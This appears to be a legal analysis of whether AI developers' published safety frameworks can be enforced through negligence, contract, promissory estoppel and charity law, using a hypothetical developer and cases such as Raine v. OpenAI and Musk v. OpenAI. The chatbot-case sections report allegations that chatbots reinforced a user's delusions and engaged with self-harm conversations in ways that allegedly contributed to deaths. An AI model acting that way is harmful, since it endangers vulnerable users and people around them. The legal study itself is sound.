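Larkfield would reply that SB 53 is a transparency law that sets no minimum level of safety. If a developer's framework counted as the legal standard, two developers could do the same thing and only the one that had promised more would be presumed negligent. Larkfield could also point to SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The commuter would have a better case if the attack had hurt 60 people than if it had hurt only the commuter, although a court might look at the danger the model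 posed rather than the number of people hurt.

A judge who rejected the presumption could still let the jury treat the violation as evidence of carelessness. Even if the presumption applied, it would usually help the commuter prove only breach. California courts generally require an underlying claim of ordinary negligence, so the commuter would still have to establish a duty.

Complying with the framework is not a complete defense. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts normally treat compliance with safety regulations as evidence of reasonable care rather than as a safe harbor, unless a legislature has provided otherwise. Compliance with a document the company wrote for itself should count for less. If Larkfield had promised only "appropriate" safeguards and decided that none were appropriate, it could truthfully say it had followed its framework, but a jury could still find it negligent.

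### Causation and the cost of losing

The commuter must show that Larkfield's carelessness was a substantial factor in causing the injury. It doesn't have to be the only cause, but Larkfield will usually win if the injury would have happened anyway, for example because the attacker would have got past the filter, used another company's model or found the instructions in a textbook.

The framework provides some evidence here. Larkfield put its model above threshold T because tests showed that it could help novices, and outside testers had failed to defeat safeguard S. Neither fact proves that the filter would have stopped this man. To prove that, the commuter would need the man's conversations with the chatbot, and perhaps an expert to test whether the filter blocks the same requests. Larkfield couldn't defend itself by claiming that the model caused the harm autonomously, because a California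 law in force since January 2026 bars developers from using that defense.

Negligence law mainly covers injury to people and damage to property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses had lost customers when a leak at a gas storage facility forced thousands of nearby residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court ruled that the businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses through negligence. A café that closed while officials cleaned the railway station would face the same obstacle.

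California also divides liability by type of loss. A negligent defendant can be liable for all of a victim's financial losses but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Say the commuter's medical bills and lost wages come to $400,000 and the jury awards $2 million for suffering. If the jury assigns Larkfield 30 percent of the fault, Larkfield owes $400,000 plus $600,000, or $1 million. The attacker owes the rest but probably can't pay it.

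A broken promise could matter most for punitive damages. California allows them when clear and convincing evidence shows malice, which includes a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, a director, officer or managing agent must have been involved. Larkfield's framework describes both the danger and the precaution, so if an executive read it and released the model without the filter anyway, a jury would have good reason to find conscious disregard.

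### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the chatbot cases

No plaintiff has yet tested these arguments in a case like the commuter's. The closest existing lawsuits involve people who died or were hurt after conversations with chatbots. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their claims include negligence and strict product liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

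In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents rely heavily on OpenAI's published documents, especially the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content about self-harm. In May 2024, days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT should not "change or quit the conversation" when a user raised mental health. In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it instead in a section on taking extra care. The parents argue that a reasonable company would have kept the old rule. They add that ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI knew how to make it refuse.

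The old rule is good evidence that refusals were feasible, but it may have been narrower than the parents allege. They say it barred any discussion of suicide, but the passage they quote defines self-harm content as material that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which doesn't obviously include a teenager describing his own despair. The 2024 version also directed ChatGPT to provide crisis resources and encourage users to seek support. OpenAI could argue that continuing the conversation was more careful than refusing.

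The parents also use the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. They infer from it that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single questions, on which the model scored 100 percent for handling requests for self-harm instructions. In longer conversations, it scored 73.5 percent. This suggests that a more realistic test was available and would have exposed the problem. But OpenAI published those results four months after Adam's death, so the parents would need internal records to prove that it knew about the weakness in time. They say its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, which could help show that OpenAI had warning that he in particular was in danger.

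The Preparedness Framework plays a smaller part because it concerns catastrophic risks and has no category for suicide. The parents do cite its audit requirement, as Florida later did. A plaintiff injured by a cyberattack or a biological weapon could rely on the framework much more.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In November 2025 it told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, from the think tank AEI, says that causation will be hard to prove in all the suicide cases because many factors influence a suicide. It adds that most of the claims would probably fail if courts decided that the First Amendment protects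 what chatbots write.

Some plaintiffs have also pleaded negligence per se, though not under SB 53, which wasn't yet in force. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* identifies four suits that base this claim on California's criminal law against aiding or encouraging suicide.

Suzanne Adams's case is closest to the commuter's because she wasn't the ChatGPT user. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Courthouse News reported that the executor of her estate alleges ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions, including that people were trying to kill him. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a Florida suit over the shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

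So far the rulings in the cases against OpenAI have been mostly procedural. A California judge is coordinating the state cases, which numbered about two dozen in July 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*), and they filed four more in October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). In April a federal judge let a suit by Soelberg's estate go ahead alongside the state case over his mother's death (Daily Journal, 2026, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). None of these decisions settled what reasonable care required of OpenAI.

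A ruling against another company, Character.AI, dealt more directly with negligence. Megan Garcia sued it in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that she hadn't alleged any legal duty and that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway denied almost all of the motions to dismiss, according to the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group that supported Garcia. She was "not prepared" at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no jury considered whether the company had been careless.

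### Is negligence law the right tool?

The most obvious objection to using a framework as evidence is that it penalizes the developer that promised most. If Larkfield promises a filter and a rival promises nothing, and both release dangerous models without one, Larkfield's victims have the better evidence. That gives companies a reason to promise less. Virginia's rule avoids this by keeping the promise from the jury, but it also hides good evidence of what the company knew and could have done. A better solution is to admit the framework and tell jurors that a company's own standard may be higher than the law's. The rival's victims could also use Larkfield's framework to show that the filter was feasible, so the rival would gain less from promising nothing.

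Damages may also be too large for the company to pay. If Larkfield is worth $5 billion, it can't pay for a $50 billion attack. The filter would cut the chance of the attack by one percentage point, which would save society $500 million on average but save Larkfield at most $50 million in damages. Since the filter costs $100 million, Larkfield would be better off financially skipping it, even though a jury would call that negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that compulsory insurance could help, though insurers usually limit how much they will cover. They also warn that liability's deterrent effect depends on a company's own estimate of the danger, so the developers that most underestimate the risk will be the least deterred.

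Negligence claims also come after the injury and can take years. Most settle before judgment, which leaves other developers with few rulings to guide them. For these reasons, van der Merwe and colleagues think negligence law should supplement regulation rather than replace it, although they think the prospect of long litigation has some deterrent value.

Courts can occasionally act before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and was an immediate danger to her. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a further hearing. But she knew who threatened her and which account he used, and the commuter could not have known either before the attack.

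## Can users and customers enforce a safety promise as a contract?

In a negligence case, Larkfield's promise about safeguard S is only evidence of what a careful developer would do. If the promise were part of a contract, breaking it would be enough for liability, even if Larkfield had been honest and careful. But contract law protects people who made a bargain, and developers address their frameworks to the public, so most users would probably lose. A business customer has a better chance, especially if it puts the promise into its own agreement with Larkfield.

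### Does publishing a framework create a contract?

A contract requires an offer that someone accepts, terms definite enough for a court to apply, and consideration, which is what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. To win damages, the person suing must also show that the breach caused a loss.

A company can make an offer to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball* (1892), the English maker of a flu remedy had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. It said it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was serious. Louisa Carlill used the product, fell ill and won her £100. Readers of the advertisement could see what they had to do to earn the money, but Larkfield's framework contains no request for its readers to do anything, so it is hard to say how a user could accept it as an offer.

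Consideration is also doubtful. A subscriber pays Larkfield $20 a month for a chatbot. Someone who compared several frameworks before subscribing could argue that the money also paid for the promise about safeguard S, but someone who subscribed a year before Larkfield published the promise gave nothing for it.

Airline passengers faced these problems after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when several airlines shared passenger records with the US government or its contractors. Northwest Airlines said in its privacy policy that it gave hotels, car rental agencies and other third parties only the "relevant" information they needed. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim in 2004, mainly because the wording let Northwest decide what was relevant and the passengers had not alleged that they read the policy (LWN, *The value of privacy policies*). A North Dakota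 judge agreed, calling the policy "broad statements of company policy", according to Internet Library. Years later, a California federal court dismissed a similar claim over a data breach at Delta (Manatt, *Court Holds Delta's Privacy Policy Isn't a Contract*).

The judge in *In re JetBlue* (2005) was more receptive, accepting that passengers might have formed a contract by booking in reliance on the airline's privacy policy. JetBlue had given passenger data to a contractor working on a Pentagon study of military base security. It argued that customers could buy a ticket without opening the policy, which was behind a separate link. The judge still dismissed the claim because the passengers had lost no money. Contract damages generally don't cover a loss of privacy, and nobody would have paid an individual passenger for the data. Holland & Knight (2006) noted that another court let passengers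 proceed on the theory that they had lost the economic value of their information.

Larkfield's promise about safeguard S is more definite than Northwest's policy because it names a threshold and a filter. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" standard for risk is closer to Northwest's wording because it leaves the decision to the company. In either case, customers would have trouble proving loss. Contract damages are meant to put them where they would have been had the company kept its promise, and most subscribers would have had the same chatbot.

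### What the terms of service take away

Customers also agree to terms of service, which developers write partly to exclude other promises from the contract. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 contain an integration clause, under which they are "the entire agreement between you and OpenAI" regarding its services. OpenAI can therefore argue that nothing in its Preparedness Framework is part of the contract. OpenAI also provides its services "as is", which disclaims warranties, and limits its liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 have a similar limit based on six months' payments. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Unless users opt out within 30 days, OpenAI also requires them to arbitrate most disputes individually, which prevents them from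 combining small claims in a class action.

California law restricts these clauses. Under section 1668 of the Civil Code, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud, willful injury to others or violations of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the California Supreme Court applied that rule to a cap on damages for willful injury. It added that companies may still limit what they owe for breaking a contract, as long as they don't also violate a separate legal duty. Releasing a model without safeguard S would also violate SB 53, so a hospital could argue that Larkfield's cap doesn't apply. No court has ruled on that argument.

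Facebook users suing Meta have avoided the integration clause problem because they are suing over promises in the terms of service and the accompanying standards. Meta wrote that it "will take appropriate action" when it learns of harmful content or conduct, and that it removes content that defrauds people. Christopher Calise lost about $49 on a car engine kit he saw advertised on Facebook and never received. He and other users allege that Meta knowingly let scammers advertise because it profited from them.

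Meta first relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. Judge Nelson (2024), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, held that Section 230 blocked the users' claims for negligence and under California's Unfair Competition Law. It did not block their contract claims, because a duty to keep a promise comes from the promise and not from publishing. He left open whether Meta's terms created an enforceable promise.

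In September 2025, trial judge Jeffrey White ruled that they did and let the case continue. Goldman, in *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, reports that White also rejected Meta's defenses based on its disclaimers. White found the warranty disclaimer irrelevant because the users hadn't claimed a breach of warranty, and he found the cap on damages unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Goldman thinks the ruling is wrong. He asks who decides what is "appropriate", and points out that Meta did remove the advertiser that cheated Calise, although the advertiser came back under another name.

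Meta has appealed. According to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*, Meta argues that its standards bind only users, that its terms describe an aspiration, and that a company offering a free service may reasonably limit its liability. In Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), six consumer and technology groups reply that "will" expresses an obligation and that Meta listed specific actions it would take. NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta, notes in its *Proposed Amicus Curiae Brief* (2025) that other cases in the same district have had the opposite outcome.

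If Facebook's promise of "appropriate action" is definite enough to enforce, Larkfield's promise about safeguard S certainly is. But a win for Facebook's users wouldn't make a separate safety framework part of a chatbot's terms of service. Such a win would help Larkfield's customers most if Larkfield's terms referred to the framework or repeated its promises.

### "Voluntary" promises and the right to revise

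In the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic calls the policy "our voluntary framework" and "a living document." Under the Second Restatement of Contracts, a company can prevent a contract from forming by indicating that it doesn't intend its promise to have legal effect. Anthropic could argue that the word "voluntary" indicates this, but the argument is weaker than it may seem, since people make most contracts voluntarily.

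A customer would have a much better argument for enforcing Anthropic's safety policy as a contract under the older text than under the current one. In March 2025 Anthropic described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

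A right to revise also weakens a promise. If Larkfield could abandon safeguard S at any time without notice, it would have promised nothing. But a right to revise with notice leaves some obligation in place. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers they would have employment security unless its business conditions changed materially. It ended the policy several years later. The California Supreme Court held that an employer may end such a policy after a reasonable time if it gives reasonable notice and doesn't take away benefits that employees have already earned. By that reasoning, Larkfield could withdraw safeguard S for future models by publishing a new framework, but it would have to do so before releasing them.

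### Relying on a promise without a contract

Promissory estoppel can make a promise enforceable even if the person who received it gave nothing in return. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a promise is binding if:

- the company should reasonably have expected someone to act, or hold back from acting, because of it;
- someone did; and
- enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

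California courts also require a clear promise and reasonable reliance. A judge can limit the remedy, often to what the person lost by relying on the promise.

In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had put nude photographs of her on fake Yahoo profiles. Yahoo's director of communications told Barnes by phone that she would have the profiles removed, but they stayed up. The Ninth Circuit let Barnes sue for promissory estoppel despite Section 230, distinguishing the promise to her from a general monitoring policy. Brooks Pierce's *New Limits Section 230 Immunity* notes that even an attempt to help a particular person doesn't always create an enforceable promise. A published AI framework looks more like a general policy than a promise to one person.

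Yolo, an anonymous messaging app used mainly by teenagers, promised everyone who installed it that it would ban users for inappropriate behavior and reveal the identities of those who sent harassing messages. Carson Bride, a teenager, received a stream of humiliating messages and searched for a way to unmask the senders before he died by suicide in June 2020. His mother later contacted Yolo several times and got no help. The company had about ten million users and no more than ten employees.

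In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc.*, the Ninth Circuit revived the family's misrepresentation claims. Judge Siler (2024) wrote that Section 230 doesn't protect companies from "breaking their promises," but he left Yolo free to argue that its statements weren't enforceable promises, or that it had addressed them to bullies rather than victims.

The family lost even though Yolo stopped defending the case. Goldman (2026) recounts in *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230* that the trial judge twice refused to rule for the plaintiffs and dismissed the suit in May 2026. The judge found terms such as "harassing messages" too subjective, thought Yolo was threatening bullies rather than promising victims anything, and doubted that the plaintiffs were justified in relying on the statements. The judge also refused to let users sue as a class, partly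 because a court would have to decide whether each person's messages counted as harassment.

Larkfield's promise would avoid some of these difficulties. Tests show whether a model is above threshold T, and a single release without the filter breaks the promise for everyone at once. But Larkfield addressed the promise to the general public, and it would argue, as the judge said of Yolo, that it was not addressing the people suing.

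The need to prove reliance would again exclude most ordinary users, but the hospital is in a stronger position. Suppose a Larkfield salesperson emailed it the framework, wrote "this is what we commit to", and knew that the hospital was choosing between two suppliers. The hospital then spent $180,000 connecting the chatbot to its records system. The email resembles Yahoo's phone call to Barnes because it gave a specific assurance to a specific customer. The hospital could seek to recover the $180,000, but it would have to explain why bearing that cost was unjust when the chatbot worked. Larkfield would also cite the integration clause in the contract the hospital signed, and argue that a business with its own lawyers couldn't reasonably rely on a promise outside that contract.

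An employee may have given up more than a user or customer. Suppose a safety researcher left a $300,000 job in Boston and moved to California because Larkfield had promised safeguard S, then resigned when it released the model without the filter. In *Toscano v. Greene Music* (2004), a manager quit one music business because another had promised him a job, which it then withdrew. A California appeals court allowed him to seek the wages he would have earned had he stayed. Larkfield's researcher did get the job, however, and would have to show that the company meant its safety promise to attract recruits. Someone who joined OpenAI's superalignment team because of the company's pledge of computing power could show this more easily, because the announcement containing that pledge also invited researchers to apply.

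Some of Anthropic's commitments are aimed directly at employees. It promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report possible breaches of its policy, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. These are probably among the easiest promises in the policy to enforce, because they are clear and concern how Anthropic will treat identifiable people. They help whistleblowers but don't require Anthropic to install any particular safeguard.

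### Writing the framework into a contract

The hospital could avoid most of these arguments by attaching a dated copy of the framework to its contract. Larkfield would warrant that it follows that version and agree to give notice before changing it. Because the hospital would struggle to prove a loss, the contract could let it cancel and recover its unused fees, or set a reasonable sum that Larkfield would owe for a breach. The contract should also exempt these payments from the cap on damages. A single hospital may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, but a large cloud company or a government might have it.

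No published contract appears to include a developer's safety framework or warrant compliance with one. Under Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The review may stop Anthropic from signing a deal that conflicts with its safety commitments, but it doesn't give the other company a right to enforce those commitments.

The US government already uses contracts to enforce other standards for AI. A July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to require that the language models they buy follow its "Unbiased AI Principles." If an agency cancels a contract because the developer didn't comply, the developer must pay for taking the model out of service. An agency could write a similar clause for a safety framework.

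A false assurance to the government can cost a company far more than a refund. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In 2022 the rocket engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. A former employee, Brian Markus, brought the case and received $2.61 million of the settlement. If a federal contract required Larkfield to monitor every test run, an engineer who knew it monitored only 80 percent could bring a similar case.

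A customer's contract claim might also survive a federal law that overrode SB 53. In the JetBlue case, the judge held that federal airline law blocked the passengers' state consumer protection claims but not their contract claim, because JetBlue had chosen its own obligations. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction under Section 230 in *Calise*. Whether that distinction would help Larkfield's customers depends on how Congress worded the law.

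## Can charity law hold a developer to its founding mission?

Unlike contract law, which protects people who made a bargain with a developer, charity law lets a state attorney general enforce a charitable purpose that nobody bargained for. It applies only to developers that are charities or that a charity controls, and OpenAI is the main example. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company that makes ChatGPT.

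### How a purpose binds a charity's assets

Anyone who holds property in a charitable trust must use it for a charitable purpose. A donor can create such a trust by giving money for a stated purpose. In California, a charitable corporation also holds its general assets in trust for the purposes in its founding documents, even if no donor attached conditions.

Courts can read a charity's founding purposes strictly. In *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977), a charity that had run a Los Angeles hospital leased it to a company and planned to spend much of the rent on medical clinics for the poor. A California appeals court ruled against the plan because the charity's founding documents committed it to running a hospital, even though the clinics were also charitable.

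OpenAI's founding purpose was looser. Its 2015 certificate of incorporation dedicated it to funding AI research and distributing technology that would benefit the public, and stated that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person." A charity with such a purpose can own a business and take in investors if it gets a fair price and the arrangement serves the purpose. Larkfield also began as a charity, and having outside shareholders is not in itself a breach. But if its directors sold those shareholders a model worth $20 billion for $1 billion, they would be diverting charitable property.

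### Who can enforce the purpose?

The state attorney general is the main enforcer of a charity's mission because its beneficiaries are usually too numerous and vaguely defined to sue for themselves. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity." The commuter injured in the railway station attack could therefore sue Larkfield for negligence but not for abandoning its mission. A member of the public can ask California's attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, but the attorney general can refuse.

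Directors can also sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a majority of the trustees of a Los Angeles college of osteopathy had voted to turn it into a conventional medical school. The California Supreme Court let the outvoted trustees challenge the change, reasoning that the attorney general might not learn of every abuse. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the same court held that a director who sues while in office can continue the suit after losing the seat.

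A donor generally gives up control of a gift, but can sometimes sue if the gift came with conditions. In *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue over claims that the university had ignored the written conditions on its $1 million gift for a professorship in heart surgery. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, six years before he sued, so he had to sue as a donor.

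### What Musk claimed

Musk gave OpenAI about $40 million between 2016 and 2020. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft became its largest backer. Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, alleging that Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman had broken a "Founding Agreement" to run OpenAI as a nonprofit for humanity's benefit.

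Musk pieced together what he called the "Founding Agreement" from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and the founders' emails and public statements. Nobody had signed a document with that name. When the founders announced OpenAI in 2015, they wrote that it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In September 2017, during talks about creating a for-profit company, Musk wrote that he would stop his funding until the others firmly committed to staying a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure."

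Musk claimed breach of contract and, as a fallback, promissory estoppel, which lets a court enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on. OpenAI denied that any founding agreement existed. Musk dropped the case in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, and filed a broader one in federal court that August.

Charitable trust law suited Musk's facts better than contract law. He had to show only that he had given money for a specific charitable purpose and that the defendants had diverted it, not that OpenAI had promised him anything in return. But it was unclear whether his gifts had a purpose that specific. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned restructuring because the existence of a trust "remains a toss-up," according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She also saw evidence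 that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. If there was a trust, she thought, the balance of fairness would "certainly tip toward plaintiffs."

In Fortune (2025), Geeta Kohli Tewari, a professor at Delaware Law School, compared a donor to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career. The comparison fits gifts without conditions, but even then a charity remains bound by its own stated purpose, which the attorney general rather than the donor would usually have to enforce.

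### How the case failed

By October 2025 the case against OpenAI had narrowed. In its *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the company asked the judge to reject four claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else). The judge refused, as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* records. Only three claims went to the jury: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust, so the jury never considered the contract, estoppel or fraud theories.

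Musk sought hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. Shortly before trial he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's nonprofit. That request fits how a charitable trust works, since diverted property goes back to the charity and not to the donor.

On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and he filed his federal suit on August 5, 2024. The charitable trust claim was therefore too late if he knew or should have known of it before August 2021, and the unjust enrichment claim was too late if he knew or should have known of it before August 2022. FindLaw reports that Musk said he discovered the claims in 2022, while OpenAI offered evidence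 that he knew by 2021. In September 2020, Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft."

The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed both claims "as untimely," according to Fortune (2026). Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). An appeal would be hard to win because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and the judge saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for this one (WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). No appeals court has ruled on the case so far.

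### What the ruling left undecided

The jury in Musk's suit against OpenAI decided only when Musk knew enough to sue. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt therefore overstated the verdict when he said, as quoted in the Daily Journal, that the jury found Musk's accounts to be "stories, not facts." The jury did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI's leaders broke it, or whether a for-profit structure is compatible with the founding mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not reach the defense that Musk had himself acted unfairly by hiring away OpenAI's staff for a rival business.

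The ruling doesn't bind the state attorneys general, who were not parties to the case. California's attorney general declined to join the lawsuit in 2025. A California statute gives that office ten years to enforce a charitable trust, more than three times as long as Musk had. The office could still have until March 2029 to bring a claim over the subsidiary OpenAI created in March 2019.

### What the attorneys general obtained

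In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware were already investigating, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. That October both offices said they would not object to the revised plan. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, and the foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

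In return, OpenAI made commitments about how it would be run. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the foundation "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors and lets it remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors must "consider only the Mission," not shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on these issues. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems," even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments.

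These terms gave the state much more definite obligations to enforce. Bonta can now ask whether directors weighed profit in a safety decision, or whether the committee still has the power to stop a release, instead of having to argue that a particular decision violated a mission to benefit all of humanity.

Some of the commitments have gaps. The foundation's control depends on its Class N shares, which the memorandum allows the foundation's board to give up. The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the memorandum doesn't expressly give Bonta a veto. Almost all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are supervising a company they help run.

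### How could a state enforce the promises?

The memorandum sets no fines, but if OpenAI stripped the safety committee of its powers, Bonta could ask the San Francisco Superior Court, the memorandum's chosen forum for disputes, to order the company to restore them. The memorandum calls its terms "Representations," which would give OpenAI only a weak argument that they merely described its plans at the time. The words "It is therefore agreed" introduce the terms, and OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the state's consent.

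Bonta also "expressly reserves all rights and waives none." He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI had omitted no material fact from the information it gave him. If it did omit one, he could challenge the restructuring itself under charity law. A court would probably be reluctant to unwind a deal in which investors hold hundreds of billions of dollars of stock, but it might order changes to the board.

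The memorandum makes it harder for OpenAI to contest the state's authority. When OpenAI (2025) answered a petition for state action in May, it left aside arguments about how far Bonta's powers extended and whether California or Delaware law applied. Five months later it signed the memorandum, which describes his responsibility for out-of-state charities with assets in California, "such as" OpenAI's nonprofit.

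Only the two states can use these agreements. Bonta named the foundation as a defendant when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the complaint's caption cites consumer protection and nuisance law.

### Has the foundation used its powers?

When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). That claim leaves out the nonprofit board's firing of Altman in November 2023. But Altman was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, which also shows how hard formal control can be to use.

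Newer evidence goes against Weissman's view. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance. The coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), which includes lawyers from the advocacy group Encode, collected this testimony in a review of OpenAI's compliance. The coalition's earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring contrary to OpenAI's mission but a substantial improvement on the first plan.

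| What OpenAI agreed to | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| The foundation controls who sits on the company's board | It still holds the shares that carry this power |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | The rule is in the company's charter, but no public record shows how directors apply it |
| The safety committee can halt releases | It formally requested two delays; the models and reasons are not public |
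| A second director serves only on the foundation's board within a year | Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined on September 9, 2026 |
| The company provides the staff and resources the foundation reasonably needs | By September 2026 there was no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |

The *OpenAI Report Card* concedes that Christiano's appointment met the requirement for a second independent director, but calls it the bare minimum. Not For Private Gain lists the rule that directors consider only the mission as "potentially noncompliant" because of the Hugging Face breach. That is a reason for Bonta to investigate, but it doesn't establish a violation, because a board can make a terrible safety decision without thinking about money. Bonta would need minutes, messages or testimony showing what the directors considered. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told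 the safety committee about the warning signs before the attack.

### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's for-profit arm, like Anthropic, is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. This constrains directors much less than charity law does, because they can lawfully give profit a great deal of weight and courts will accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. Unusually, OpenAI's charter bars directors from considering profit when they decide safety issues.

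Shareholders need a much larger stake to sue over that balance in a private company than in a listed one. In OpenAI's company, they would need 2 percent of the stock, which was worth $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its shareholders could sue with $2 million of stock, or about 16,700 shares at the early December price of roughly $120. A small group of wealthy individuals could afford that, but they would still have to persuade a judge that the board's balance was indefensible.

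Shareholders can also vote to drop the purpose, and in Delaware a simple majority is now enough. Musk's AI company, xAI, was a Nevada benefit corporation when he first sued OpenAI, but it had given up that status by May of that year.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was never a charity, so it has no charitable assets for a state to protect. It tried to secure its mission instead through the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of its directors, a number designed to grow to a majority of the board.

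The trust resembles the OpenAI Foundation in its power over board seats, but outsiders have less ability to hold it to its purpose. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic and groups of long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake could enforce the trust agreement. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, but it means investors could weaken the body meant to check their influence. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their own class of shares, which is another reason to doubt how much the trustees could do in a serious dispute.

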